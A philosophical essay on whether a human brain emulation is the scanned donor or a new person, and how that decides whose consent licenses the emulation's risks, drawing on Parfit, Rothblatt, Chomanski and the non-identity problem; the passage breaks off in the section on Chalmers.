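# Who bears the risks of a human brain emulation: the donor or a new person?

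## Why it matters who bears the risks of an emulation

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the causal workings of a particular scanned brain closely enough to produce its mental functions. The idea is also called mind uploading. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published a technical roadmap for it in 2008, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

The moral problem arises if the technology works and an emulation is conscious, so that it can think, remember and suffer. The donor, the human whose brain is scanned, will have agreed to the procedure beforehand, but some of its risks will fall on the emulation. If the emulation is the donor, living on in a different medium, the donor has risked their own life, as a mountaineer does. If the emulation is somebody else, the donor has agreed to let a laboratory put another person at risk.

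A convincing imitation of a person raises this problem only if it has a serious claim to be that person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing simulation from emulation. A simulation matches its target's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them because it has the same internal causal dynamics, down to some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it has none. An emulation might have a serious claim to be the diarist, but the diary model does not.

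### Scan, model, run

The scan has to show individual synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another, and present methods can do this only in dead tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron across the sections, and people correct the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues call the process "inherently destructive". Ideally, technicians also make a long recording of the brain's activity before the donor dies, because how strongly and how fast the neurons drive one another can't be determined from the wiring alone.

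In the second step, modellers turn the map into a model by giving each neuron a rule for when it fires and each synapse a strength. Electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that determine these rules and strengths in a living brain, so modellers fit them to recordings where they have any and infer the rest. In the last step, a computer runs the model forward in time, feeds it sensory signals, and passes its motor output to a simulated or robotic body.

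A non-destructive scan would leave the donor unharmed while an emulation ran elsewhere. No existing scanner is close to making this possible. Functional MRI and EEG are harmless, but they cannot pick out single neurons, let alone synapses. Philosophers discuss the case anyway because, if the donor survives, it is clearly harder to claim that the emulation is the donor. A laboratory could also wait to do a destructive scan until the donor has died of something else. The scan then would not shorten the donor's life, but the emulation would still face the same risks.

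### The state of the work in late 2026

Among animals with complex behaviour, research is furthest along in fruit flies. Berg, Beckett and colleagues released a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in an autumn 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, and Google Research announced the map in *A connectomics milestone* (2026). A similar map exists for a female.

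Two papers that ran such maps in simulated bodies give mixed evidence of a working emulation. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned the female map into a network of 172,433 spiking neurons, using the settings of an earlier brain model without tuning them. The virtual fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, but only 18% when they shuffled which neuron connects to which. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, ran both the male and the female map and got a more modest result. Sugar made the virtual flies extend the proboscis, and their legs resisted a push, but they did not walk on six legs or keep themselves stable in the air until Muñoz Arias added engineered controllers. Muñoz Arias also rebuilt a published odour-navigation system, apparently the one from Minnick and colleagues, and found that the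 navigation came from a hand-written steering rule that took a single number from the network.

Minnick and colleagues also report results that bear on what a flawed emulation might be like. When they ran their network exactly as mapped, an odour activated 68% of the cells in a region where 5 to 10% respond in a living fly, and the activity continued after the odour input stopped. Two cells that quieten this region in the fly excited it in the model, because software had misidentified the transmitter they release. The model behaved wrongly even though its wiring was real. When people began posting videos of the virtual fly playing computer games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

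Mammals are much further off. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, out of some 70 million in the whole brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that mapping the rest would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. The proofreading figure is probably too high now, since Zanichelli and colleagues find that better automatic tracing has brought the cost of proofreading down to about that of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre. The largest mapped piece of human brain is also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

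Simulations can now match the human brain in size. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the human count, on a Chinese supercomputer. Its wiring was derived from MRI, which does not resolve synapses, so it is not an emulation of anyone's brain. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience and cell-biology institute in Seattle, estimated that full emulation would take three to eight years for the fly and the larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human.

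### What can go wrong

The donor may die. In an interview about his paper *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg said he expected the process to destroy the original brain. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reported that this would make it equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success. Sandberg also described emulation as a way to escape mortality, but only "assuming one agreed emulations were a continuation of one's identity". Someone who does not agree will think the donor dies even if the procedure is technically perfect.

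Early scans may be flawed, and the emulations made from them may be confused, ill or in pain. Sandberg, in a passage that BioEdge quotes, argues that if we may not pull the plug on a human in that condition, we may not do it to an emulation either. He foresees a growing number of emulation "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure. Accurate emulations can suffer too, because they have lost a body and perhaps a family, and they may hate the life they signed up for.

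An emulation would also be helpless against whoever runs its hardware. It could lack all privacy, as Gizmodo noted in its coverage of Sandberg's work, and others could copy, edit or erase it in an instant. Hospital patients also depend on other people, but nurses can't pause them or restore them to an earlier version. This dependence affects consent, because a volunteer in medical research may normally withdraw at any time, by leaving if necessary, while an emulation can withdraw only if the operator does as it asks.

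### Harm to oneself, harm to others

Discussions of dangerous choices usually start with the harm principle from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may use compulsion against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. Friends may try to talk a mountaineer out of a climb, but may not use force to prevent it. A risk that falls only on the person who chooses it is a self-regarding risk, and Mill's principle protects the choice even when it is foolish. Mill did allow one exception, which is uncomfortably close to the emulation's position. He held that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should have no force, because the seller uses freedom to abolish it.

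Ana the mountaineer, however, does the climbing herself, whereas a laboratory cuts the donor's brain, models it and runs the emulation. Because the laboratory does this to another person, one might think that Mill's protection of self-regarding choices does not apply.

It matters who bears a risk because that person's consent can license it, which means making it permissible to impose a risk that would otherwise wrong them. For example, a surgeon who cuts open a patient's abdomen without consent commits assault, but the same cut is treatment if the patient consents. The patient has a claim against being cut, and can waive that claim because it is the patient's own. Mill allows for such cases by extending liberty to conduct that affects others with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". An older legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, holds that no wrong is done to someone who is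 willing.

Consent to a risk waives only the claims of the person who gives it. A kidney transplant from a living donor requires the donor's consent to the removal and the patient's consent to the implant, and neither can consent for the other. Parents can consent for their children, but that authority depends on the child's interests, and the parents' own willingness to take risks does not extend it. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a case about a girl who sold religious magazines in the street, the US Supreme Court said that parents may be free to make martyrs of themselves, but this does not mean they may make martyrs of their children.

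The laboratory's involvement changes who acts, but not whose consent the act needs. A laboratory needs the donor's permission to expose the donor to danger, while exposing someone else requires that person's permission or some other justification.

### What it means to be the donor

The word "same" has two meanings, and confusing them would undermine the argument. It can mean exactly alike, as two copies of a paperback from one print run are, though they are still two books. It can also mean one and the same individual, which is called numerical identity. A bicycle with new paint and a new saddle is still the same bicycle in this sense, even though it looks different. Numerical identity is therefore compatible with a great deal of change, and exact likeness does not guarantee it.

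Two further relations come from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Psychological connectedness consists of direct mental links between two times. For example, a woman remembers last night's dinner, posts a letter she meant yesterday to post, and is still afraid of dogs. Connectedness comes in degrees, and she has far more of it with herself last week than with herself at eight. Parfit counts it as strong when the number of direct links is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in nearly everyone's life.

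Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Suppose the woman is now eighty and remembers nothing of the summer when she was eight. At forty she still remembered some of it, and at eighty she remembers a good deal of being forty. She now has few direct connections to the girl, but she is still continuous with her because each day of her life was strongly connected to the next.

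Philosophers agree that a faithful emulation would start out with the donor's memories, plans and fears, and so with strong connectedness to the donor. They disagree about whether this makes the emulation numerically identical with the donor, or whether it is a new individual who closely resembles the donor. Continuity cannot be the same thing as identity, because two emulations made from a single scan would both be continuous with the donor but would still be two individuals.

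### The argument, stated twice

With these terms in place the argument is short. Here it is on the supposition that the emulation is the donor:

1. Running the emulation exposes it to risks of damage, distress and helplessness.
2. The emulation is numerically identical with the donor.
3. So these risks fall on the donor and on no one else.
4. A competent adult's free and informed consent licenses a risk that falls only on that adult.
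5. The donor has given such consent.
6. So the donor's consent licenses the risks.

And on the supposition that the emulation is someone else:

1. Running the emulation exposes it to risks of damage, distress and helplessness.
2. The emulation is numerically distinct from the donor.
3. So these risks fall on someone other than the donor.
4. Consent removes a wrong only for the person who gives it.
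5. The emulation has not consented, and could not have done so before it existed.
6. So no one's consent licenses the risks.

The donor, the form and the procedure are the same in both arguments. The two versions of premise 4 are two parts of one rule about consent, and a person can consistently accept both. The arguments reach different conclusions only because they differ on premise 2.

Both versions leave out the donor's relatives and assume that a person can validly consent to such grave dangers. Mill's remarks on slavery give some reason to doubt that such consent is valid. Premise 4 in the first version also assumes that a sharp line between oneself and others is what matters morally, which Parfit challenged.

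The conclusion of the second version does not establish that the laboratory acts wrongly. Parents bring children into a dangerous world without asking them, and most people think this is often permissible. But if making an emulation is permissible in the same way, the reason must be the emulation's own prospects and how others will treat it, rather than the donor's courage.

The donor's risk of death also changes with premise 2, so neither version includes it. If the emulation is the donor, the donor survives a destructive scan that produces a working emulation. If the emulation is someone else, the scan kills the donor, and the donor's consent covers that death if consent can cover any death.

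### Ana's hundred runs

An invented case makes the stakes easier to count. Ana, whom we met on the mountain, is a competent adult. A laboratory offers to scan her brain and run one emulation of it, and gives her an honest account of the odds. She understands them and agrees freely. If the laboratory carried out the process 100 times, it would get the following results:

| | In severe distress | Not in severe distress | Total |
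|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful emulations | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Altered emulations | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| All emulations | 20 | 80 | 100 |

An altered emulation is one whose memory, character or feeling differs markedly from Ana's because of scanning or modelling errors. The hundred runs are only a way of stating probabilities. Ana goes through the process once, and it produces one emulation.

If every emulation would be Ana, she has accepted a one-in-five chance of severe distress for herself. If every emulation would be someone else, the whole risk falls on a person who was never asked. Severe distress affects about 3% of the faithful emulations and 60% of the altered ones, so 18 of the 20 bad outcomes happen to minds that differ markedly from the one that gave consent.

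## Two proposals: Rothblatt's same person and Chomanski's new person

Martine Rothblatt, an American lawyer and entrepreneur, holds that a person and their software copy are the same person, so the person's own request is the only consent needed. Bartlomiej Chomanski, a philosopher at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, considers an emulation that had no say in its own creation and asks what could still make creating it acceptable.

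### One person in two places

Rothblatt writes about "mindclones", which are not brain emulations. Hiscott's *Martine Rothblatt explains the future of mindclones* describes how a mindclone is made from a mindfile, a store of the digital traces a person leaves behind. A program called mindware, which can think and feel as human minds do, adjusts its own settings to match the personality in the file. Nobody scans a brain, so a mindclone is closer to the language model trained on a diary than to an emulation. But Rothblatt's argument about consent depends only on the copy having the same mind, and the case for that is stronger with an emulation than with a mindclone.

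She made the argument in 2011 in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. On her view a person is a mind rather than a body, and the mindclone has the same mind as its original. So when the mindclone becomes conscious, an existing consciousness expands into a second medium and no new one begins. If the mindclone feels pain or fear, someone who already existed feels it. Rothblatt thinks people may authorise drastic changes to themselves, and she sees no ethical objection to a person ordering twenty-two plastic surgeries and ending up almost unrecognisable. She regards mindcloning as "cyber surgery" of the same kind, so the original's request is enough to authorise it. Her one condition is that nobody may ask a doctor to harm them without a compensating benefit.

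Rothblatt's proposal depends entirely on the claim that the mindclone and the donor are the same person. In an earlier IEET essay, from 2009, Rothblatt supports this claim with some algebra. Let *a* be a person's identity, *b* the memories and patterns of thought that define it, and *c* the mindclone that reproduces them. If *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. But *b* stands for both the set of memories in the brain and the set in the computer, which are exactly alike but numerically distinct.

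Rothblatt could reply that a person is a pattern, as a novel is a pattern of words, and that one novel can exist in many copies. This view is coherent, but it doesn't solve the problem of consent. Damaging one copy of a novel leaves the others intact. Likewise, even if a person is a pattern, one running copy can be in pain while the other is not, and someone has to consent to the risk of that pain.

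She also says that identity comes in degrees. In another essay, IEET's *How can a mindclone be an exact copy of a person's mind?*, she asks only that the mindclone's pattern of forgetting be "comfortably similar" to the original's. That standard would be reasonable for psychological connectedness, but the algebra works only with a relation that carries over from one step to the next, and similarity doesn't. Someone comfortably similar to a person who is comfortably similar to Ana may not be much like Ana.

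### Who feels the operation

A patient who consents to a facelift bears its after-effects, but Rothblatt's original consents and then feels nothing that happens to the mindclone. Readers raised this objection in the comments on Rothblatt's 2009 essay *What Are Mindclones?* A reply, evidently hers, grants that one will feel pain the other does not. It argues that today's Rothblatt doesn't feel the pain of last year's Rothblatt either, yet they are still the same person.

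The reply shows that a pain can be mine even if I don't feel it now. But consent is given to future events, and a woman who agrees on Monday to an operation on Friday will be there on Friday to feel it. An original who stays alive beside a mindclone will never feel the mindclone's pain in the original's own life. Rothblatt expects the two to synchronise their memories over fast links, so the original might come to remember the pain. However, she also holds that they would remain one person if they chose never to synchronise, like a blackjack player who splits a pair of eights, so the analogy can't depend on the link.

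Surgery also differs because a patient can refuse the next operation, and no second patient has an equal right to insist on it. Suppose a mindclone begs its operator to stop while the original, comfortable at home, wants the run to continue. If they are one person, that person is consenting and refusing at the same time, and Rothblatt gives no rule for choosing between the two answers. It seems obvious that the sufferer's answer should count. If it does, the mindclone has a claim of its own that the original cannot waive, and the original's request was never enough on its own. A quotation under the headline of Hiscott's article, apparently from Rothblatt herself, even asks for a mindclone's legal recognition as "an independent person".

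Theories of branching offer other ways to describe an original and a copy who live side by side, but the original doesn't feel the copy's pain under any of them. The surgery analogy fits a destructive scan much better, because one person is anesthetized, one wakes up, and nobody else remains. On a psychological theory of identity, the person who wakes may well be the patient.

### Consent from a guardian

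In the 2011 essay, Rothblatt also answers people who do not accept that the mindclone is the original. Nobody can consent to being born, she points out, so someone else must consent on the newcomer's behalf, as parents do when they agree to experimental treatment for a newborn. For a mindclone, the proxy could be a guardian or an institutional review board, the kind of committee that approves research on human subjects. The proxy must have the mindclone's best interests in mind and not be concerned mainly with the experiment's success.

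Rothblatt also proposes staged trials. Engineers would first build the capacity to reason, then add feelings that end in a "black box" where nobody feels them, and then add the original's memories. They would connect these parts last, which she expects to produce a conscious subject. The committee would have to approve that step beforehand. At first it would allow a sliver of consciousness for a very short time, and then more once earlier trials had caused no pain or fear. If instruments showed a serious problem, the operators would put the mindclone into "sleep mode". Even so, Rothblatt accepts that researchers may create some tortured minds by accident.

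A guardian applies a different standard from a person choosing for herself. If the risk is her own, Ana can reasonably accept a one-in-five chance of severe distress because she is curious or likes being first. A guardian has to ask whether the process is good for the emulation, and Ana's curiosity is not evidence for or against that.

Rothblatt blurs this difference at one point. After proposing a guardian, she writes that people might instead consent to the use of their donated mindfiles in medical research, provided they know the risks. If the mindclone is a different person, the donor is consenting only to the use of their own data, much like a tissue donor.

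In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of eager volunteers. Emma can't be identical to all of them, and it seems strange to think that their enthusiasm permits what the company then does to her. The company also couldn't easily get Emma's own consent afterwards. Bradley and Saad call this a start-up problem, because the process that shapes Emma into someone who agrees has to begin before she can agree to it. The problem is subtler for an emulation of Ana, which would wake up seeming to remember signing the form and might sincerely say that it had consented. If it is a new person, it inherited that memory from Ana, who actually signed.

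The staged trials also have problems. An emulation reproduces the causal workings of a whole brain together, so it has no obvious module for feeling that engineers could leave disconnected, although they could limit a run to a second or two. Rothblatt compares the early trials to drug tests, which begin with a tiny dose in a healthy volunteer. But unlike the volunteer, the first briefly conscious mindclone would not have agreed to take part.

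Sleep mode ends an emulation's distress but leaves open what to do with it afterwards. Sandberg mentioned in Gizmodo that an emulation could be shut down or stored indefinitely. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection as one of the ethical issues. If each of those emulations is a separate person, they do not benefit from the final version's good life. Bradley and Saad compare this to stealing from one person and giving a generous gift to a stranger.

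### The genie's offer

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, supposes that engineers have learned to keep emulations from suffering needlessly. He thinks an emulation's dependence on whoever controls its hardware would still be a problem. He borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis: one party is vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. It is greater when fewer people can supply the thing, when the need is more important, or when the supplier has more discretion, and all three apply to emulations.

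Creating an emulation with an adult's mind imposes vulnerability without consent, because the emulation might depend on its operator for as long as it exists. Most adults are also vulnerable to others, such as friends who could betray them or pilots who could crash, but they usually choose their friends and flights, and few friendships put one person's survival in the other's hands. Small children depend on others for survival without having chosen to, but they grow up.

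To find out when this is wrong, Chomanski imagines a man, Balthasar, in a world with many frozen embryos that will probably never develop. A genie offers to turn one of them into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar alone alter the child's moods, intelligence and personality, or kill the child at the press of a button. If Balthasar refuses, the embryo loses its chance of a human life. In the first version, everyone, including Balthasar, always does what justice requires, and Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it. In the second, people are selfish and enjoy cruelty, and he thinks both the offer and the acceptance are wrong. The real world lies between these two, and he leaves open whether they would be wrong there.

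The child never consents in either version, so the lack of consent can't be what makes the second one wrong. Chomanski concludes that permissibility depends, at least largely, on what others will do with their power. This weakens any quick inference from "the emulation did not consent" to "the laboratory may not run it". The laboratory's good intentions are also not enough, since somebody else may later own the hardware.

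Chomanski considers licences for creators, monitoring and punishment, but the people who run these systems have interests of their own. He also doubts the review boards Rothblatt relies on. Some of the research he cites is very critical of their record, and other studies find no agreed way to measure whether they protect anyone. He is more hopeful about competition. Emulations could earn money and pay rival agencies to protect them, or they could choose their citizenship. Either way, they could leave any protector that treated them badly.

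This might work for an emulation that can hold a job, but it would do little for the 18 severely distressed altered emulations in Ana's hundred runs, some of which might be too confused to sign a contract. Chomanski admits that emulated animals could not communicate their choices or enter agreements, and suggests that outsiders could sue on their behalf. Damaged human emulations would probably need the same arrangement.

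In a footnote, Chomanski writes that "things would be easier" if emulation preserved personal identity, because people could contract for the protection of their emulated lives before the procedure. This is a narrower point than Rothblatt's, since Chomanski does not say that the donor's consent would settle the matter. A donor could also arrange protection for a new person, as parents set up a trust for a child, but someone who expects to live under the contract has more reason to check its terms. His contrast with air travel also implies, though he does not say so in the footnote, that if the emulation is the donor, the donor has chosen the vulnerability, even though it is far deeper and longer than a passenger's.

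### When nobody can be asked

Medical research already has rules for subjects who cannot consent. US federal rules ordinarily allow research with children in three cases. The first is when the risk is minimal, roughly that of daily life or a routine check-up. The second is when the risk is higher but the study offers the child a direct benefit that justifies it and compares well with the alternatives. The third is when the study offers no such benefit but the risk is only slightly above minimal, and the study must then be likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's own condition. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research, also allows no more than minimal risk in studies that will not benefit people who cannot consent.

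A one-in-five chance of severe distress is well above minimal risk, so Ana's laboratory would have to show a direct benefit to the emulation. But a sick child who doesn't get an experimental drug stays sick, while an emulation that isn't created never exists. If existence counts as a benefit, almost any life worth living will meet the requirement, however hard it is. If existence doesn't count, the laboratory has no benefit to weigh against the risk and is never allowed to proceed. The rules don't resolve this problem because they were written for subjects who already exist.

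Philosophers call this difficulty the non-identity problem, and Roberts (2024) surveys attempts to solve it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Nonidentity Problem*. In Gregory Kavka's example, a couple signs a $50,000 contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child suffers but has a life worth living. If the couple had refused, they would very probably have conceived a different child or none, so the contract did not make this child worse off. If an act can be wrong only when it is bad for someone, the couple seems to have done nothing wrong. Almost everyone finds that conclusion outrageous, but it is hard to say which step is mistaken. Ana's laboratory could likewise defend itself by arguing that an emulation whose life is hard but worth living would not exist if the laboratory had refused to run it.

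The defence does not cover a life too bad to be worth living, as some of the lives in severe distress might be. It also covers only the act of creation. An operator who carelessly edits an existing emulation or leaves it in pain makes it worse off in the ordinary sense. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine parents who painlessly kill their happy son on his ninth birthday because they would rather buy a boat. The parents plead that they would never have had him if they had known they must support him until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza reject this excuse and conclude that those who create a conscious being owe it more than they owe a stranger.

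It is also less clear for emulations than for children who would have existed otherwise. Suppose the laboratory could keep Ana's scan for ten years and then run it with a better model. If that would produce a different person, today's emulation can't complain that the laboratory should have waited. If it would produce the same person with a better start, running the scan now makes that person worse off, and the non-identity defence fails. Roberts discusses a similar proposal, that the same child might have come from a different egg and sperm, and doubts that we can really believe it. It is easier to believe that two runs of one scan would produce the same person, though the laboratory could do both and would then have two emulations.

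Some philosophers accept this conclusion, which others find outrageous. David Boonin argues that creating a person whose life is worth living wrongs nobody, and that we resist this because low well-being usually means that someone is worse off than they could have been. Roberts replies that people still condemn such choices when they clearly distinguish having low well-being from being worse off than one could have been.

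Others deny that an act needs a victim to be wrong. Total utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of well-being, would say the laboratory should wait if waiting would produce a happier emulation, regardless of who that emulation would be. But their theory also implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, flourishing one, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. This is especially awkward for the theory when applied to software, because an operator could create such a population by copying files.

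A third group tries to show that an act can wrong a person without making them worse off. James Woodward gives the example of an airline clerk who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated Smith's rights. The slave child's rights might be violated in the same way. Parfit answered that a person who is glad to be alive may in effect waive such a right. A similar case is an unconscious patient whose consent a surgeon presumes. But the patient will die without the operation, whereas no emulation yet exists who needs the laboratory to act. Any presumed waiver would also depend on what the emulation would say, so Ana's signature could not provide it.

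Seana Shiffrin argues that an act can harm someone even if it leaves them better off overall, as when someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits the recipient on the head. Bonnie Steinbock avoids the word "harm" and asks whether the new life reaches a decent minimum, with a reasonable promise of pleasure, learning and relationships. Both proposals leave it unclear where to draw the line, but Steinbock's gives a laboratory something to check before it runs an emulation. Others focus on the creator's attitude and ask whether the creator has seriously weighed the hardships the new person will face.

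Roberts's own solution does not apply well to emulations. She argues that before conception any particular child's chance of existing is tiny whatever the parents choose, so the wrong choice does not improve the child's chances and may leave the child worse off. But a particular emulation will almost certainly exist if the laboratory runs the scan, and won't exist if the laboratory refuses.

For a laboratory that believes it is making a new person, Steinbock's minimum and the special duties of a creator are the most usable standards, because they do not require anyone to compare a life with non-existence. They ask much more of the laboratory than Ana's signature does:

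| Question about Ana's process | If the emulation is Ana | If the emulation is a new person |
|---|---|---|
| What does Ana's consent cover? | The scan and the risks of the run | The scan and the use of her data |
| Who else must approve the run? | Nobody on the emulation's behalf, though doctors may refuse to harm Ana without benefit | A guardian or board that judges the emulation's interests |
| Is a 20-in-100 chance of severe distress acceptable? | Yes, if Ana understands it and expects a benefit worth the risk | Only if the emulation's own prospects justify it and its life is likely to reach a decent minimum |
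| Must the laboratory wait for a safer method? | No, if Ana prefers not to wait | Probably, on most replies to the non-identity problem |
| Who arranges protection from the operator? | Ana, by contract before the scan | The laboratory and outside institutions, until the emulation can choose its own protectors |
| Who speaks for an emulation too damaged to speak? | Someone who represents Ana | Someone independent of both Ana and the laboratory |

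## A destructive scan followed by one emulation

Suppose the scan destroys Ana's brain, the laboratory runs a single emulation, and the emulation is faithful. It wakes with her memories, her temper and her plan to climb again next summer. Like the other faithful emulations in her hundred runs, it faces about a 3% risk of severe distress. No living Ana or second emulation has a rival claim to be her. If it is ever possible to survive a scan, it should be possible here, and philosophers who think nobody can survive one have to explain what this case lacks.

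### A trip to Mars

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a traveller who presses a green button to start a scanner. It destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record reaches Mars by radio in three minutes, and a machine there builds an exactly similar body out of new matter. The traveller is unconscious for about an hour, which feels like a moment to him, and wakes up on Mars with the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some readers think this is just the fastest way to travel. Others think the traveller dies on Earth and the man on Mars, whom Parfit calls his Replica, is somebody else.

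Ana's procedure preserves less than a teletransporter would. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, points out that a teletransporter preserves the body's physical organisation, while uploading preserves only functional organisation and runs it on different hardware. But he thinks that if emulations are conscious, the two cases raise closely related questions about survival.

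People who regard the machine as transport usually hold some version of the psychological theory of identity. It goes back to John Locke, who thought that remembering an experience makes someone the person who had it. That can't be right as it stands, because Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, and he was certainly the one who put it on. So Parfit puts psychological continuity, with its overlapping chains, in the place of direct memory. On the resulting theory, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if:

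1. the later person is psychologically continuous with the earlier one;
2. this continuity has the right kind of cause; and
3. no other person is also psychologically continuous with the earlier one.

Identity, on this theory, consists in nothing beyond facts like these.

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, objected that Locke's theory is circular. He argued that we can remember only our own experiences, so memory presupposes identity and cannot explain it. Parfit replies with a wider notion, quasi-memory. Someone quasi-remembers an experience if they seem to remember it, somebody did have it, and the apparent memory depends on that experience in the right way. If surgeons copied some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, Jane would quasi-remember things that happened to Paul. Likewise, we can say that Ana's emulation quasi-remembers signing the consent form without first deciding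 whether it was the one who signed.

Ana's case meets the first and third conditions, so whether she survives depends on the cause. Parfit shows why the cause matters with the example of a climber who is knocked out in a fall. His companion later tells him what he shouted just before the accident, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but he isn't remembering it, because his impression comes from what his companion told him. The narrow version of the psychological theory therefore requires the normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain, so on that version Ana dies in the scan.

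Parfit thinks the narrow version is too strict. He gives the example of artificial eyes that send the optic nerve the same signals as natural ones. We might refuse to call the result "seeing", but it would be just as good. In the same way, he argues, continuity through a scanner is just as good as continuity through a brain. Under one wider version of the theory, any reliable cause is enough, and under the widest, any cause is enough.

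The difference between them matters to Ana, since only 70 of her 100 runs produce a faithful emulation. If 70% is too low to count as reliable, a perfect emulation would not be Ana merely because the method often goes wrong. That seems odd, and Parfit's own answer avoids it. A patient completely cured by an unreliable treatment has no reason to mind that it usually fails.

Parfit also doubts that it matters much whether the Replica is the traveller. Suppose a club stops meeting, and some of its members later start a club with the same name and rules. Once we know this, there may be nothing left to discover about whether it is the same club. Parfit thinks questions about persons can be empty in the same way. In his view, the traveller should care about psychological continuity and connectedness, whatever their cause, so teletransportation is about as good as ordinary survival. He admits that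 he might still be afraid to press the button, much as he is afraid when he looks down from a skyscraper and knows he is safe. He also requires the new body to be enough like the old one to allow full connectedness, so Ana's emulation would need a body, real or simulated, in which it could still want to climb.

If Parfit is right, Ana has as much reason to care about the emulation's 3% risk as about a 3% risk from ordinary surgery, and her consent seems to cover the emulation as well as it covers her own future. But he reaches this result partly by lowering the value of ordinary survival, which he says is little better than being destroyed and replicated. So his argument could weaken the consent patients give for themselves rather than strengthen Ana's.

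### An organism, a brain or a further fact

In *To be human is to be animal*, Eric Olson asks instead what we are, and answers that we are biological organisms, members of the species *Homo sapiens*. This view, called animalism, implies that Ana exists only as long as her organism does. The scan kills the organism, and nothing that happens in a computer afterwards can bring it back.

The best argument for animalism starts with the human animal in Ana's chair. It has her brain, so presumably it can think. If Ana is something other than this animal, every thought of hers has two thinkers, and she cannot tell which of them she is. It is much simpler to say that she is the animal.

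The usual objection to animalism involves head transplants. Suppose surgeons put Ana's head on the body of another woman, whose own brain was dying. Most people would expect Ana to wake up with a new body. Most animalists have to say that the other woman wakes up and falsely believes she is Ana. A defender of the psychological theory can also answer the claim that Ana and the animal would be two separate thinkers. An animal digests by having a stomach that digests, and it might likewise think by having a part that thinks, in which case Ana would be that part.

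On the same-brain view, Ana survives only if her brain, the part of her that thinks, continues to exist. Weber gives the case for this view in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. If surgeons could remove everything except Ana's brain and keep it working normally, her mental life would continue, and it is hard to deny that she would still exist. Weber quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who calls the brain the only part of himself "whose destruction I could not possibly survive". The same-brain view fits our reaction to head transplants better than animalism does, but it still implies that Ana dies in the scan, because the scan destroys her brain.

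Parfit asks why the brain should be special when we are willing to replace a kidney. The only good answer seems to be that the brain carries our psychology, but then a duplicate with the same psychology should do just as well. He allows a mild preference for keeping the original brain, like the wish to keep one's own wedding ring instead of an identical new one, but thinks it would be irrational to care a great deal. A believer in the same-brain view can reply that this comparison begs the question, because people who care about the ring don't think they would die without it.

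According to the last theory, identity is a further fact beyond any amount of physical or psychological continuity. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, shows the theory's appeal by imagining an operation that replaces half of your brain with silicon circuits. Somebody will wake up with many of your traits, and you want to know whether it will be you. It seems that either you will experience waking up or you won't. "Partly" and "it depends how you define it" don't seem to be possible answers, although they would be good answers about a nation or a ship. Butler held this view, and Richard Swinburne has defended it more recently. Both accept that it requires an indivisible soul, which Parfit thinks we have no reason to believe in. A variant of the theory keeps the further fact but doesn't require a soul.

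On this view, Ana might or might not survive the scan, and examining the emulation would not reveal which. It would say it was Ana either way. Weir argues that this creates a conflict for uploading enthusiasts. Their wish to live on makes sense only if identity is a further fact, but they think uploading works because they think identity is just a pattern. Ana faces the same conflict if she signs because she badly wants to go on living and trusts the scan because she thinks she is a pattern.

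### Slowly or all at once

Chalmers gives one argument that a person would not survive a destructive scan and one that she would. The first starts with a scan that leaves Ana's brain intact. We would naturally say that the living woman is Ana and the emulation is not. It is hard to see how destroying her brain could then turn the emulation into her.

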